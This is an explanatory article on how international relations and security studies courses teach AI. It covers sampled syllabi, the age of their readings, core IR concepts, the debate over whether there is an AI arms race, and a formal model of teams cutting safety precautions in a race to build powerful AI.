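# Artificial intelligence in security studies and international relations curricula

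## What does a newcomer need to know before reading an international relations syllabus on AI?

International relations (IR) is the academic study of how states deal with one another and with the companies, international bodies and armed groups that act across borders. Most universities teach it as a branch of political science. Over the past decade, IR instructors have begun teaching about artificial intelligence (AI), usually as one of several technologies that may change which states are powerful and how they fight. The undergraduate course materials published as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Emerging Technology and International Security* (2024) cover AI alongside drones, genome editing, 3D printing and cyber warfare, and the instructor frames them all with theories about the causes and conduct of war.

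Most of those theories predate the technology. In the self-study syllabus *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, Zwetsloot (2018) warned that almost none of the listed texts on strategic concepts mention AI. A newcomer therefore needs to learn the older vocabulary first.

### The fields and their institutions

Security studies is the part of IR concerned with war and safety, though scholars disagree about its scope. Walt (1991) defined it as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, drew three concentric circles. The core is military science, which covers how technology, organisation and tactics win battles. The middle ring is strategic studies, which covers how political ends and military means interact. The outer ring is security studies, which covers everything that bears on the safety of a political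 community. The choice of definition affects which AI topics belong to the field. Autonomous weapons fit both definitions, but rules about who may buy computer chips fit Betts's outer ring much more easily than Walt's definition.

Security scholars and strategists also differ in training and outlook. Rovner had experience of both camps, having done graduate work in security studies at MIT and taught at the US Naval War College before writing *Warring Tribes Studying War and Peace* (2016). Most security scholars are political scientists who build and test general theories, while most strategists are historians who draw on Thucydides and Clausewitz. Rovner suspected that security scholars see the outbreak of war as a failure and that strategists see war as sometimes necessary. *Professor, Tear Down This Wall*, a reply in War on the Rocks, called some of these contrasts illusory but accepted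 the central one, that security scholars want to prevent and regulate war while strategists want to be ready to win it. Both essays rely on insiders' impressions rather than survey data.

Three kinds of institution teach this material. A political science department mainly does research and trains researchers. A policy school prepares students for jobs in government and the organisations around it. For example, Columbia University's *Military Technology Assessment* (2026) links its subject to work in think tanks, Defense Department offices and congressional staffs. A war college belongs to the armed forces and teaches officers, usually in mid-career, to plan and direct the use of force. These categories overlap. In the Georgia Tech graduate seminar *Science, Technology, and International Affairs I*, Lindsay (2023) gave all students the same term paper assignment, in which master's students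 had to show that they could write a research or policy paper and doctoral students that they could do publishable research.

### What a syllabus can prove

A syllabus sets out a course's aims, schedule, readings and assignments. Researchers also use syllabuses as data. A 2019 post on the London School of Economics (LSE) blogs argued that they show which ideas and voices a discipline treats as essential, and which drop out over time. *What's in a Syllabus?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, reports on a dataset of graduate reading lists in political science. The most frequent international relations reading was a 1995 article by James Fearon, with 63 appearances, followed by Kenneth Waltz's book *Theory of International Politics*, with 45.

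A count like that is good evidence of what instructors think students should read, but much weaker evidence of what happens in class. Lindsay told the 2023 class that it might not get to every reading and might stray into topics outside the list, and advised students to skim. Lindsay (2024) announced in the syllabus for a later seminar, *Science, Technology, and National Security*, that nobody would record the lectures, so outsiders have no recording to compare with the reading list. Some syllabuses are only plans when they go online. Krause (2026), for example, had not yet filled in the time and room in *Science, Technology, and International Affairs*.

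The page numbers on a syllabus can still be informative. The MIT course assigns Fearon's article in a session on information, but only 20 of its 36 pages. The assigned pages, listed on MIT OpenCourseWare, stop about where Fearon's long discussion of broken promises begins. A reader who saw only the title would overestimate what the students had been asked to learn. A handful of public syllabi also cannot represent the whole discipline, because some instructors never publish theirs.

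### The ideas that courses assume

Instructors vary in how much theory they expect students to know. Lindsay's 2023 seminar required a working knowledge of the origins of wars, alliances and international institutions. The MIT course has no prerequisites and covers the main tenets of IR theory in one early session. The ideas below appear in nearly every discussion of AI in relations between states.

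**Anarchy**, in IR, means that no authority stands above states to make and enforce law. It does not mean chaos, since states still trade, sign treaties and mostly live in peace. But if one state attacks another or breaks a promise to it, the wronged state has no police to call.

**Realism** treats this condition as the main fact of world politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, realists see states as the principal actors, each responsible for its own survival and therefore seeking power. They expect competition and doubt that moral norms restrain states much.

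**Liberal institutionalism** also assumes self-interested states under anarchy. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) argues that such states will still cooperate where they share significant interests, and that institutions help them by supplying information, making deals easier to reach and making promises more believable.

The two schools disagree about uncertainty. Realists hold that a state that cannot read its rival's intentions must assume the worst. Keohane and Martin replied that worst-case planning is costly, so states have good reason to fund an institution that gives them more information about each other. For AI, the practical question is whether any inspector or treaty body can find out enough about a rival's AI programme to make worst-case assumptions unnecessary.

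The **security dilemma** explains how states that want only safety can still frighten one another. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. His example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain lived on imports and needed a fleet strong enough to keep the sea lanes open, but such a fleet could also seize German colonies and stop German trade. Germany built a powerful navy of its own. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring anyone nearer to Berlin. Jervis called this view half correct, because Germany did intend its navy for use against Britain, but the British overlooked that their own navy had long threatened Germany. Real cases often mix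 fear and ambition in this way, and governments have trouble telling which they face.

The severity of the security dilemma depends on the **offence-defence balance**, which is whether attacking or defending is easier. Jervis split this into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attacking forces. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in hand. Where defence is cheap and waiting is safe, states can protect themselves without alarming their neighbours much. In 1914 the European armies believed that attackers had the advantage and rushed to move first, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. The navies in the same crisis knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns favoured the defender, and they prepared to wait. Leaders' beliefs about a technology can therefore matter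 as much as what it does. This is relevant to AI because nobody has fought a war between great powers that both use it heavily.

Jervis added that a state can reassure everybody by buying defensive weapons only if those weapons look different from offensive ones.

**Deterrence** means persuading an opponent not to act by making it believe that it would lose more than it would gain. In the standard nuclear case, each side protects enough weapons from a surprise attack to destroy the attacker afterwards. A threat alone is not enough. Zwetsloot's notes pair deterrence with assurance, because an opponent has little reason to hold back against a state that seems to have unlimited aims. Much of this theory rests on deduction because, as Betts recalled, the civilian strategists of the Cold War had almost no cases to study.

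The last idea, the **commitment problem**, is the hardest. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things and two such states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever wins. The stronger state can expect 70 from war (80 minus 10) and the weaker one 10 (20 minus 10). Any peaceful split that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than war.

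Fearon found two main answers. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it, so they may misjudge which splits are acceptable. The second is that they can see a good split but cannot trust it to last. A weaker state that expects a breakthrough next year to reverse the odds will gladly promise to leave the present division alone. But once it is strong, it will have every reason to demand more, and under anarchy nobody can hold it to its word. The state that is stronger today may therefore prefer to fight now, although both sides lose by fighting. Even honest leaders cannot solve this problem because, as Jervis observed, they cannot bind their successors.

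Fearon also thought that the security dilemma, as scholars usually present it, fails to explain war. It may explain why states are afraid and why they arm, but not why they fail to strike a bargain. Much of the debate about AI concerns this gap. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's logic and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state nears artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The conclusion follows only if the lead would be decisive and rivals could see it coming. If an advantage in AI arrives gradually, or rivals can catch up within months, they have much less reason to strike first.

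### Why AI fits these ideas awkwardly

AI differs in three ways from Jervis's example, the battleship. A battleship has one purpose, a navy owns it, and spies can easily count how many a rival has.

AI is dual-use, meaning the same technology serves civilians and soldiers. A model that finds flaws in software helps owners repair them and intruders break in, so Jervis's solution to the security dilemma, buying visibly defensive weapons, is mostly unavailable. Another Georgia Tech syllabus, for a course on infrastructure and the international system, treats dual use as normal for modern technology, with civilian systems becoming relevant to security because they are widespread, privately run and hard to replace quickly.

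AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that spreads through the whole economy. A government that tries to hold back a rival's military AI will probably hold back the rival's hospitals and factories too, and the rival may reasonably see the policy as an attempt to keep it poor.

Private companies build most AI systems. Realists treat states as the main actors in international politics, but firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train leading models and sell them across borders. A government that signs an agreement on AI is making promises about how firms will behave, though it may supervise them only loosely. This adds a difficulty to the commitment problem that governments didn't face when they made promises about their own fleets.

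Finally, part of the technology is software. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and no treaty can recall those copies. Counting copies is of little use because their number can double overnight. According to Zwetsloot's notes on verification, cooperation often never starts when states cannot observe whether others comply.

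Making a new model depends much more on physical resources. A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, consists of an enormous set of numbers called weights. In training, a computer shows the model a piece of text with the continuation hidden, compares the model's guess with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next guess better. It repeats this over trillions of words, and further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Training takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large data centres. The developer also needs data, such as text, computer code, images and examples that experts have written or graded, and engineers who can design the training, keep the machines working and notice when something goes wrong. Chips still matter after training, because every answer to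 a user takes computation. Somebody who steals the weights but has few chips can run the model only on a small scale.

A state can try to deny a rival the data, engineers or advanced chips needed for AI. Data are easy to copy, and engineers can change employers or countries. Advanced chips are easier for governments to control because they are physical goods that few firms can make and that have to cross borders.

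Courses therefore cover AI under four subjects: competition between states, chips, military use and treaties. Competition is the broadest. Krause's course description describes states as racing to lead in AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and biotechnology, and the underlying question is whether a lead in AI turns into lasting power. Chips have become a separate subject because the United States has used controls on their sale to slow China down. Under military use, students ask what armies do with AI, whether it favours the attacker, and whether it pushes leaders to act too fast in a crisis. Treaties raise the commitment problem again, along with the difficulty of verification. A state that gives up some use of AI has to know that its rival has done the same and will still be doing so under the next government.

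## Which courses teach AI, how much time do they give it, and how old are their readings?

Instructors fit AI into courses that otherwise have little in common, as a sample of nine public course documents shows. All nine are from the United States. Eight date from 2018 to 2026, and one is undated. Stanford and MIT supply two each, and the instructor Henry Farrell wrote another two. The courses fall roughly into five types: courses wholly about AI and security, surveys of emerging technology, courses on technological rivalry, political economy courses, and courses on governing AI that set aside one session for geopolitics.

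### The sampled courses

The oldest document is Zwetsloot's syllabus, a reading guide for self-study. It grew out of a two-week research bootcamp that Zwetsloot organised at Yale in May 2018. Zwetsloot wrote it for people new to both fields, AI researchers curious about IR, and IR scholars who wanted to work on AI. Instructors could borrow from it, though Zwetsloot expected a class version to be much shorter. Its first part covers AI and national AI strategies, the second covers strategic concepts such as bargaining and deterrence, and the third applies those concepts to arms control, arms races, earlier technologies and the role of government.

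The bootcamp had concentrated on arms control and arms races, so the syllabus does too. Zwetsloot listed the subjects that get little coverage as a result, including economic competition, industrial policy and long-term governance, and conceded that the readings were "heavily skewed towards a Western perspective". Of the four introductory readings on China, only the State Council's 2017 plan for AI comes from China.

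Of the sampled courses, only Zwetsloot's is entirely about AI and security. Outside the sample, Carnegie Mellon's *A Strategist's Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close, but it assumes less prior knowledge. Students with no technical background first learn the main kinds of machine learning, then look at uses in surveillance, defence, political campaigns and trade.

Courses that survey emerging technology treat AI as one topic among several. The MIT undergraduate course from autumn 2024, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, begins with seven sessions on theory and forecasting, spends two on dynamite and stealth aircraft as historical cases, and then covers the newer technologies one at a time. MIT Seminar XXI, a programme for senior national security officials, covers similar topics for an older audience. Its reading list for 5 January 2026, MIT's *Emerging Technologies*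 (2026), has only two headings, AI and synthetic biology.

Lindsay's graduate seminar at Georgia Tech in spring 2025 is harder to classify. Its topic was "automation, broadly construed", and the class met every two weeks to discuss one book. The first was the *Iliad*, which Lindsay chose to show what war was like long before digital technology. Later books covered early control systems, computer security, economic competition and China's strategy. The class reached AI on the battlefield in the seventh of eight meetings and ended with ethics. One student also reviewed a second book at each meeting, and three of these eight books have AI in their titles.

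Courses on technological rivalry start from the contest between states. Steve Blank, Joe Felter and Raj Shah taught *Technology, Innovation and Great Power Competition* at Stanford in 2021. According to Blank (2021), the class had covered only military technology the year before, and the instructors widened it to every instrument of national power, from diplomacy to law enforcement. Stanford listed it under both international policy and management science, and it drew students from computer science, law, business and political science. Half the grade came from a group project for which students had to interview people in government and industry. Each team finished with a presentation and a paper of 3,000 to 5,000 words, according to the course's wrap-up post. Blank wrote of students "joining this fight" and hoped they would help the United States use its power better.

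Farrell's *Clashing Information Orders*, taught at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in autumn 2024, looks at rivalry from more than one side. Farrell posted the reading list in a personal newsletter, Programmable Mutter, as *A syllabus for the new global politics*. Students first learn how machine learning, chip supply chains and the internet work. They then spend two weeks on each of the United States, China and the European Union, with one week on its domestic information economy and one on its power abroad. The next three weeks cover the clashes between them. The readings include a good deal of work that Farrell wrote or co-wrote, and Farrell invited students to disagree with it.

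Sankaran's University of Texas course, *Supercomputers, Bombs, and Geopolitics*, focuses on one part of the rivalry, computing power. It begins with how faster computers help weapons designers, moves to earlier attempts to deny technology to rivals, and uses both to judge today's export controls. It requires no training in science or engineering. The public description has no date, session list or readings.

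Farrell's second course, on the political economy of AI, is for master's students in international policy. Farrell knew of no other syllabus on the subject when posting the draft on Programmable Mutter in 2025. After an opening section on competing forecasts, the course covers AI's inputs (capital, chips, energy and human knowledge), its effects (on markets, the state and culture) and the disputes over it. Geopolitics is one of those disputes, along with work and the idea of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

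The last type is the broad course on governing AI. A lawyer, a political theorist and two computer scientists teach *Governing Artificial Intelligence* at Stanford (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025). The course is listed in law, computer science, communication and political science, and has no prerequisites. Students outside the law school write a philosophy paper and a group policy memo, and design a test for an AI capability such as deception. Most of the twenty lectures concern domestic law, companies and technical methods. The twelfth covers export controls, the chip supply chain, misuse of models, international oversight and differences in values between societies, all in ninety minutes.

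### How much time AI gets

Six of the sampled courses have enough of a schedule to count.

| Course | Meetings counted | On AI | Share | Related meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, Stanford, 2021 | 8 classes with published summaries | 1 | 13% | 1 on autonomy, 1 on semiconductors |
| MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024 | 26 sessions | 2 | 8% | 1 on drones and autonomous weapons |
| Farrell, SAIS, 2024 | 14 weeks | 2 | 14% | 2 on semiconductors |
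| Lindsay, Georgia Tech, 2025 | 8 meetings | 1 | 13% | all on automation |
| Farrell, political economy, 2025 | 14 weeks | all | 100% | 1 on geopolitics, 1 on chips |
| Persily and colleagues, Stanford, 2025 | 20 lectures | all | 100% | 1 on national security and geopolitics |

Zwetsloot's guide has no meetings, and Sankaran's schedule is not public. Seminar XXI's list covers a single day, and 8 of its 14 required readings are about AI.

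These shares depend on what counts as a session. MIT's 26 sessions include an exam, student presentations and the opening weeks of theory. Only 13 deal with particular newer technologies, and two of those (15 per cent) are on AI, as many as on cyber warfare and twice as many as on biotechnology. Lindsay's figure could also be higher, since several of the books about automation are relevant to AI without being mainly about it.

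Even on generous assumptions, a student gets little time on AI and world politics together. The security and rivalry courses spend one or two meetings on AI, and the courses devoted to AI spend one or two on geopolitics. *Politics of AI* (Paci, 2026), a newer Stanford course outside the sample, gives geopolitics two of its sixteen sessions, one on the United States and China and one on developing countries.

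### How old the readings are

The table gives an estimate of how old the required readings are in five of the sampled courses. The estimate is the gap between the year the course was taught and the median year of the readings (the middle value when the years are in order). It covers only readings with a year on the syllabus, taken from the sessions on AI or, in the Stanford governance course, from the lecture on geopolitics.

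| Course | Taught | Readings counted | Median year | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, Stanford | 2021 | 12 | 2018.5 | 2.5 |
| MIT OpenCourseWare | 2024 | 5 | 2020 | 4 |
| Farrell, SAIS | 2024 | 8 | 2023 | 1 |
| Persily and colleagues, Stanford | 2025 | 5 | 2024 | 1 |
| MIT, Seminar XXI | 2026 | 8 | 2022 | 4 |

With so few readings, swapping one article could move a median by a year. Seminar XXI's gap is also overstated because the session took place five days into 2026, so the real gap was closer to three years. Still, the two surveys of emerging technology have the oldest reading lists, perhaps because their instructors also have to keep up with topics like gene editing or 3D printing and have less time to replace the readings on AI.

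*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which Greg Allen and Taniel Chan published with Harvard's Belfer Center in July 2017, has stayed in use particularly long. Zwetsloot listed it in 2018, Blank and colleagues required its summary in 2021, and Seminar XXI assigned fifteen pages of it in January 2026, when it was eight and a half years old. Instructors may have kept it partly because no newer text has replaced it. In *AI IR*, Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024) described research on AI and international relations as thriving but still fragmented.

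### What the lag costs

Four of the five required AI readings in MIT's undergraduate course, and five of the eight on Seminar XXI's list, were published before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to large language models, at the end of November 2022. The undergraduate course's article on how AI works, from *Scientific American*, dates from August 2017, so it doesn't cover the systems students were probably using for their homework.

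The instructors could also bring a class up to date with guest speakers, or correct an old article in a lecture. Representatives of the US Air Force's AI Accelerator spoke at MIT, and the Stanford class in 2021 heard from the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. But a student preparing alone, or an outsider using the public list, would have only the readings.

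New readings can also go out of date, sometimes faster than old ones, so a small gap in the table doesn't guarantee that a text is current. For their October 2025 lecture on geopolitics, Persily and colleagues required a 2025 RAND explanation of the "diffusion framework", a US rule on exporting AI chips. Their supplementary list included the government's announcement that it was withdrawing the rule. The required reading therefore described a policy that no longer existed, though it could still teach students how such a rule would work.

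Course descriptions also go out of date. The entry for Columbia's *Building AI Tools* (2026) lists Google's Bard among recent chatbots, although Google had renamed it Gemini two years earlier.

Some instructors plan for readings to go out of date. Farrell left the last week of the SAIS course without readings because "things move fast in this space". Persily and colleagues reserved the right to change readings until two weeks before each lecture. They evidently did so, since their syllabus is dated September 2025 but includes a newspaper article from November. Zwetsloot meant to update the 2018 guide every few months, but the public copy is still labeled "v1".

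Another way to keep readings current is to assign commentary instead of scholarship. *AI Geopolitics* (Reilly, 2026) assigned three articles for a spring 2026 class, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, so the readings were on average one year old. All three came from the business newsletter Stratechery, so students got recent facts, but mostly from one publication's perspective.

Courses have good reason to keep some old texts. Zwetsloot reasoned that if the world needs international cooperation to get the benefits of AI and avoid catastrophe, then studies of why cooperation succeeds or fails are highly relevant, whether or not they mention AI. The guide recommends Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control*, from the early 1960s, as still the best introduction to its subject. Better AI models do not change how hard it is for a state to trust a rival's promise. Paci's course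 also uses older readings. The two required readings for its July 2026 session on US–China competition date from 2019 and 2022, and one presents a theory of how states exploit their position in economic networks.

Researchers rely on old ideas as well. In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode reviewed the field and found that much of the work uses well-established concepts, with the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics as its main themes. This is limited evidence that the old concepts suit AI, because scholars tend to apply the concepts they learned as students whether or not they fit. Bode also found newer studies that try to extend the old frameworks, for instance by rethinking what counts as technology or which actors matter.

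Zwetsloot gave an example of how an old theory can mislead. Work on arms races usually assumes that a government that buys weapons has less to spend on everything else. Investment in AI, however, may pay for itself through commercial sales and leave a country with more to spend. A student who applied the older assumption to AI would expect the cost of racing to slow governments down, which might not happen.

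The argument for assigning old theory does not apply to most of the AI readings in MIT's undergraduate course, which describe the technology or how armed forces and governments were adopting it. Such material goes out of date fastest. Most of the course's theory comes in other sessions, where students read Jack Levy on the offence-defence balance from 1984 and Stephen Rosen on military innovation from 1988. The Belfer report also surveys a technology and its likely effects, and it was written before most of the systems that students now use. It would be a good historical source on what experts expected in 2017, and an instructor could ask students which of those forecasts came true.

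Publication years are a crude measure of how old a reading is. Lindsay's eight books have a median year of 2021 only if the *Iliad* is dated by its 2023 translation.

### Signs of growth, and the missing survey

In *From AI to Immigration, New Courses and Task Forces Tackle Issues* (2026), the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs announced a student task force on AI policy and a graduate course for autumn 2026, taught by Alexander Glaser, on the dual-use aspects of AI and robotics.

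Columbia's *AI & Conflict Prevention* (2025) is a seminar on how governments and organisations use AI to anticipate political, economic and military trends. When it was offered again a year later, all 25 seats were taken by 13 August, before term began, according to Columbia's *Fall 2026 International Security & Diplomacy IA6000* (2026). *Data and Conflict*, in the same listing, was also full. Small seminars can fill for reasons other than interest in AI, such as a popular teacher or a convenient hour.

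AI is less visible in the spring timetable. Columbia's *International Security & Diplomacy Courses in the Spring 2026 Semester* (2026) lists 28 distinct courses, six with "cyber" in the title and none with AI. A course on military technology may well include AI without naming it in the title, and the seminar on conflict prevention ran in the autumn. But cyber conflict has had longer to become a specialism with its own courses, while AI is more often taught within courses on other subjects.

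Many new courses with AI in the title are about using it. *Building AI Tools*, for instance, counts towards Columbia's policy skills requirement for master's students. In Texas A&M's *Fall 2026 Course Offerings* (2026), *AI Enabled Research* replaces *Field Research Methods*. A count of course titles that included such courses would exaggerate how much students learn about AI as a matter of international politics.

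The profession's own discussions also tend to focus on how AI affects teaching rather than on AI as a subject. Duck of Minerva's *What Politics and IR can teach AI pedagogy* (2026) reports on a workshop, run with the British and American-based international studies associations, that was prompted by AI's effect on teaching practice. Jones, Lynch and Telhami describe a survey of Middle East scholars that covered AI's role in the classroom for the first time. In December 2025, however, the International Studies Association (ISA) co-hosted a webinar on preparing students to understand AI's effects on the world, Council on Foreign Relations' *Teaching in the AI Era* (2025). The American Political Science Association (APSA) has a task force on AI, which Persily co-chairs.

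None of these efforts counted courses, and no published survey appears to show how many IR or security studies programmes teach AI. The most likely source of such a figure would be the Teaching, Research, and International Policy project (TRIP) at William & Mary, which has surveyed IR scholars since 2004. TRIP's *Faculty Surveys* describes the 2014 round, in which 5,139 scholars in 32 countries replied, about 41 per cent of those eligible, but reports no results on AI courses. TRIP's latest faculty survey dates from 2022, so it could not have captured most of the growth in AI teaching since ChatGPT.

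A future round of the TRIP faculty survey could settle the matter. *Teach a Student to Fish*, an article on how IR scholars teach, has already used TRIP data to compare classroom practices among respondents in the United States. But the questions would have to cover more types of courses. The teaching questions deal especially with introductory IR courses, according to TRIP's *Faculty Survey Methodology*, while most of the sampled courses are electives or graduate seminars.

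## How do courses teach AI as great-power competition?

Stanford's 2021 course and Farrell's 2024 course at SAIS each devote a class session to AI competition between powerful states, including the question of whether it is an arms race. Students in the Stanford course advise one of the competitors, while Farrell's students compare three.

### Two class sessions

The Stanford instructors split national power into seven instruments, usually abbreviated DIME-FIL: diplomacy, information, military strength, the economy, finance, intelligence and law enforcement. To slow a rival's AI programme, for example, a government could restrict investment, prosecute people who steal designs, or ask allies to stop selling the rival equipment.

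The fifth class, which Blank summarised for readers outside Stanford, covered AI. Four of the required readings came under the heading "The AI Arms Race: Fact or Fiction?". Two were magazine articles from 2018, one about the danger of an "AI cold war" and one by the investor Kai-Fu Lee on why China could move faster than the United States. The others were the Belfer Center report from 2017 and an article in which Paul Scharre denies there is an arms race. Students also read about AI strategy in China, in Russia, and in the United States under three presidents. In class, they first discussed whether a former Air Force software chief was right that America had already lost the AI battle to China. The written discussion questions were about how students assessed the United States' AI strategy and what they would advise the Biden administration to do about it.

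All three guest speakers worked or had worked for the Defense Department. One of them, Mike Brown, explained why the department depends on companies for AI. Defence's share of the world's research and development had fallen from 36 per cent fifty years earlier to 4 per cent by 2021. Five large technology firms were spending $70.5 billion a year on research, compared with $6.2 billion for the main US defence contractors.

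Blank drew five lessons from the class, among them that China and Russia have made AI a national priority. None of the five settles whether the arms race is fact or fiction. Similarly, in the opening class, the instructors asked whether "great power competition" accurately describes US relations with China and Russia, and they assigned two articles by critics of the idea. But the first lesson Blank published for that day was that the United States is in such a competition and, in many areas, not winning. The discussion may well have been more open than the summary.

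The 2021 reading list for *Technology, Innovation, and Great Power Competition* does not represent the course's later years. By autumn 2024, the instructors required no complete texts after the first lesson. They expected students to work through large numbers of policy documents with AI tools and to interview 40 people for their projects.

In Farrell's week on "Clashes over AI", students first consider the question "What exactly is an arms race?", then whether there is one over AI and, if so, what kind, according to the reading list on Programmable Mutter. They then compare the strengths and weaknesses of the United States, China and the European Union. The first required reading is Asaro's article *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019). Testimony to Congress by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on how to counter China's economic aggression comes third, so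 students who read in order will have thought about the term before they reach his case for action.

Including the European Union also makes it harder to answer the question with a simple yes. Europe and the United States disagree about AI too, mostly over regulation and markets, but nobody expects them to fight, so a student has to explain what makes the American rivalry with China different. Neither course's session requires a Chinese government document on AI, so students learn about the Chinese side of that rivalry mainly from Western analysts.

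### Is there an AI arms race?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from military competition between the states rather than domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most expect unusually rapid growth in spending or forces.

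The United States and China arguably meet the conditions of comparable strength and linked policies, but Scharre argued that they do not meet the condition on spending. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre later told Rodriguez in an interview that the share was roughly 1 per cent.

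Scharre also objected to the word "arms" because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Horowitz (2018) had made much the same point in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Most private investment in AI does not go into weapons, so in Scharre's view, including it would raise the spending total but make the word "arms" less accurate.

Scharre still worried about military AI. He thought the competition was better described as a security dilemma, which can do harm even when budgets barely grow. Each side may automate more decisions because it fears that the other will react faster, and armed forces may rush new systems into service. As an example of rushing, Scharre cited the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash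 that killed 19 people.

The strongest reply to Scharre is that the figures are right but the test is poorly suited to AI. Wallace's threshold applies to total military spending, and AI was too small a part of the US budget to affect the total much. Suppose the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending every year from $5 billion and kept all other spending constant. The whole budget would not have grown by more than 10 per cent in a year until the fifth doubling, when AI would already have made up nearly a fifth of it. A spending test would therefore detect an AI arms race very late.

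Military budgets would also be the wrong place to look if commercial AI can quickly become military power. Brown's figures suggest that the Pentagon's budget is a poor measure of the AI available to it. On the most extreme view, the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a decisive advantage over all others, so a commercial laboratory could matter more than any weapons programme. People who expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly have much less reason to count company spending as arming. Much of the disagreement about the label comes from different forecasts of how quickly commercial AI will become military power.

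A race can also be defined by motive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) propose that a country is racing if it makes its decisions on AI mainly to reach artificial general intelligence before others. There is some evidence of this motive in Washington. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build such AI, and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". But they conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They worry that the United States could provoke the race it believes it is already in, and that a rival might then win, the competition might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI.

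By Wallace's definition, there was no AI arms race when Scharre wrote, and if an arms race is defined by motive, the evidence is stronger for one side than for the other. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, a summary of a 2025 article by Schmid, Lambach and colleagues, takes a middle position. It describes AI policy as a mixture of economic, security and status motives that leaves room for cooperation, which countries rarely use.

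### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI might cut corners. Zwetsloot placed it first among three readings on the idea of an AI race, but warned that none of them goes very deep.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team loses everything.

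A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to almost 51 per cent and its expected payoff to about 0.505, even after allowing for the small risk of disaster. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety.

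Teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would no longer raise their expected payoff. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it would now be less safe by ε. Teams therefore stop at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. In the example, *s* is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25, half what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

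More knowledge makes the outcome worse. Suppose both teams can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader can take some precautions, but if it takes too many, the other team will gain by dropping its own and overtaking. The highest level of safety the leader can choose without prompting this is Δ/*e*. With two teams and µ = 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster at *e* = 1 is two thirds.

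The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to this case and two others, with µ = 1 throughout.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | Disaster risk if everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and, in these cases, when there are fewer teams. "Racing to the Precipice" therefore suggested building trust between groups and encouraging them to merge. The risk also falls as µ rises, because skimping on safety gains a team less when skill counts for more. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1.

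Sharing the prize reduces the danger too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. If all the teams value those causes fully and the winner gives away half, the effect on safety is the same as halving enmity. In the two-team example with public information, the risk falls from 67 to 42 per cent. But the promise has to be credible, and a winner might become powerful enough to ignore it.

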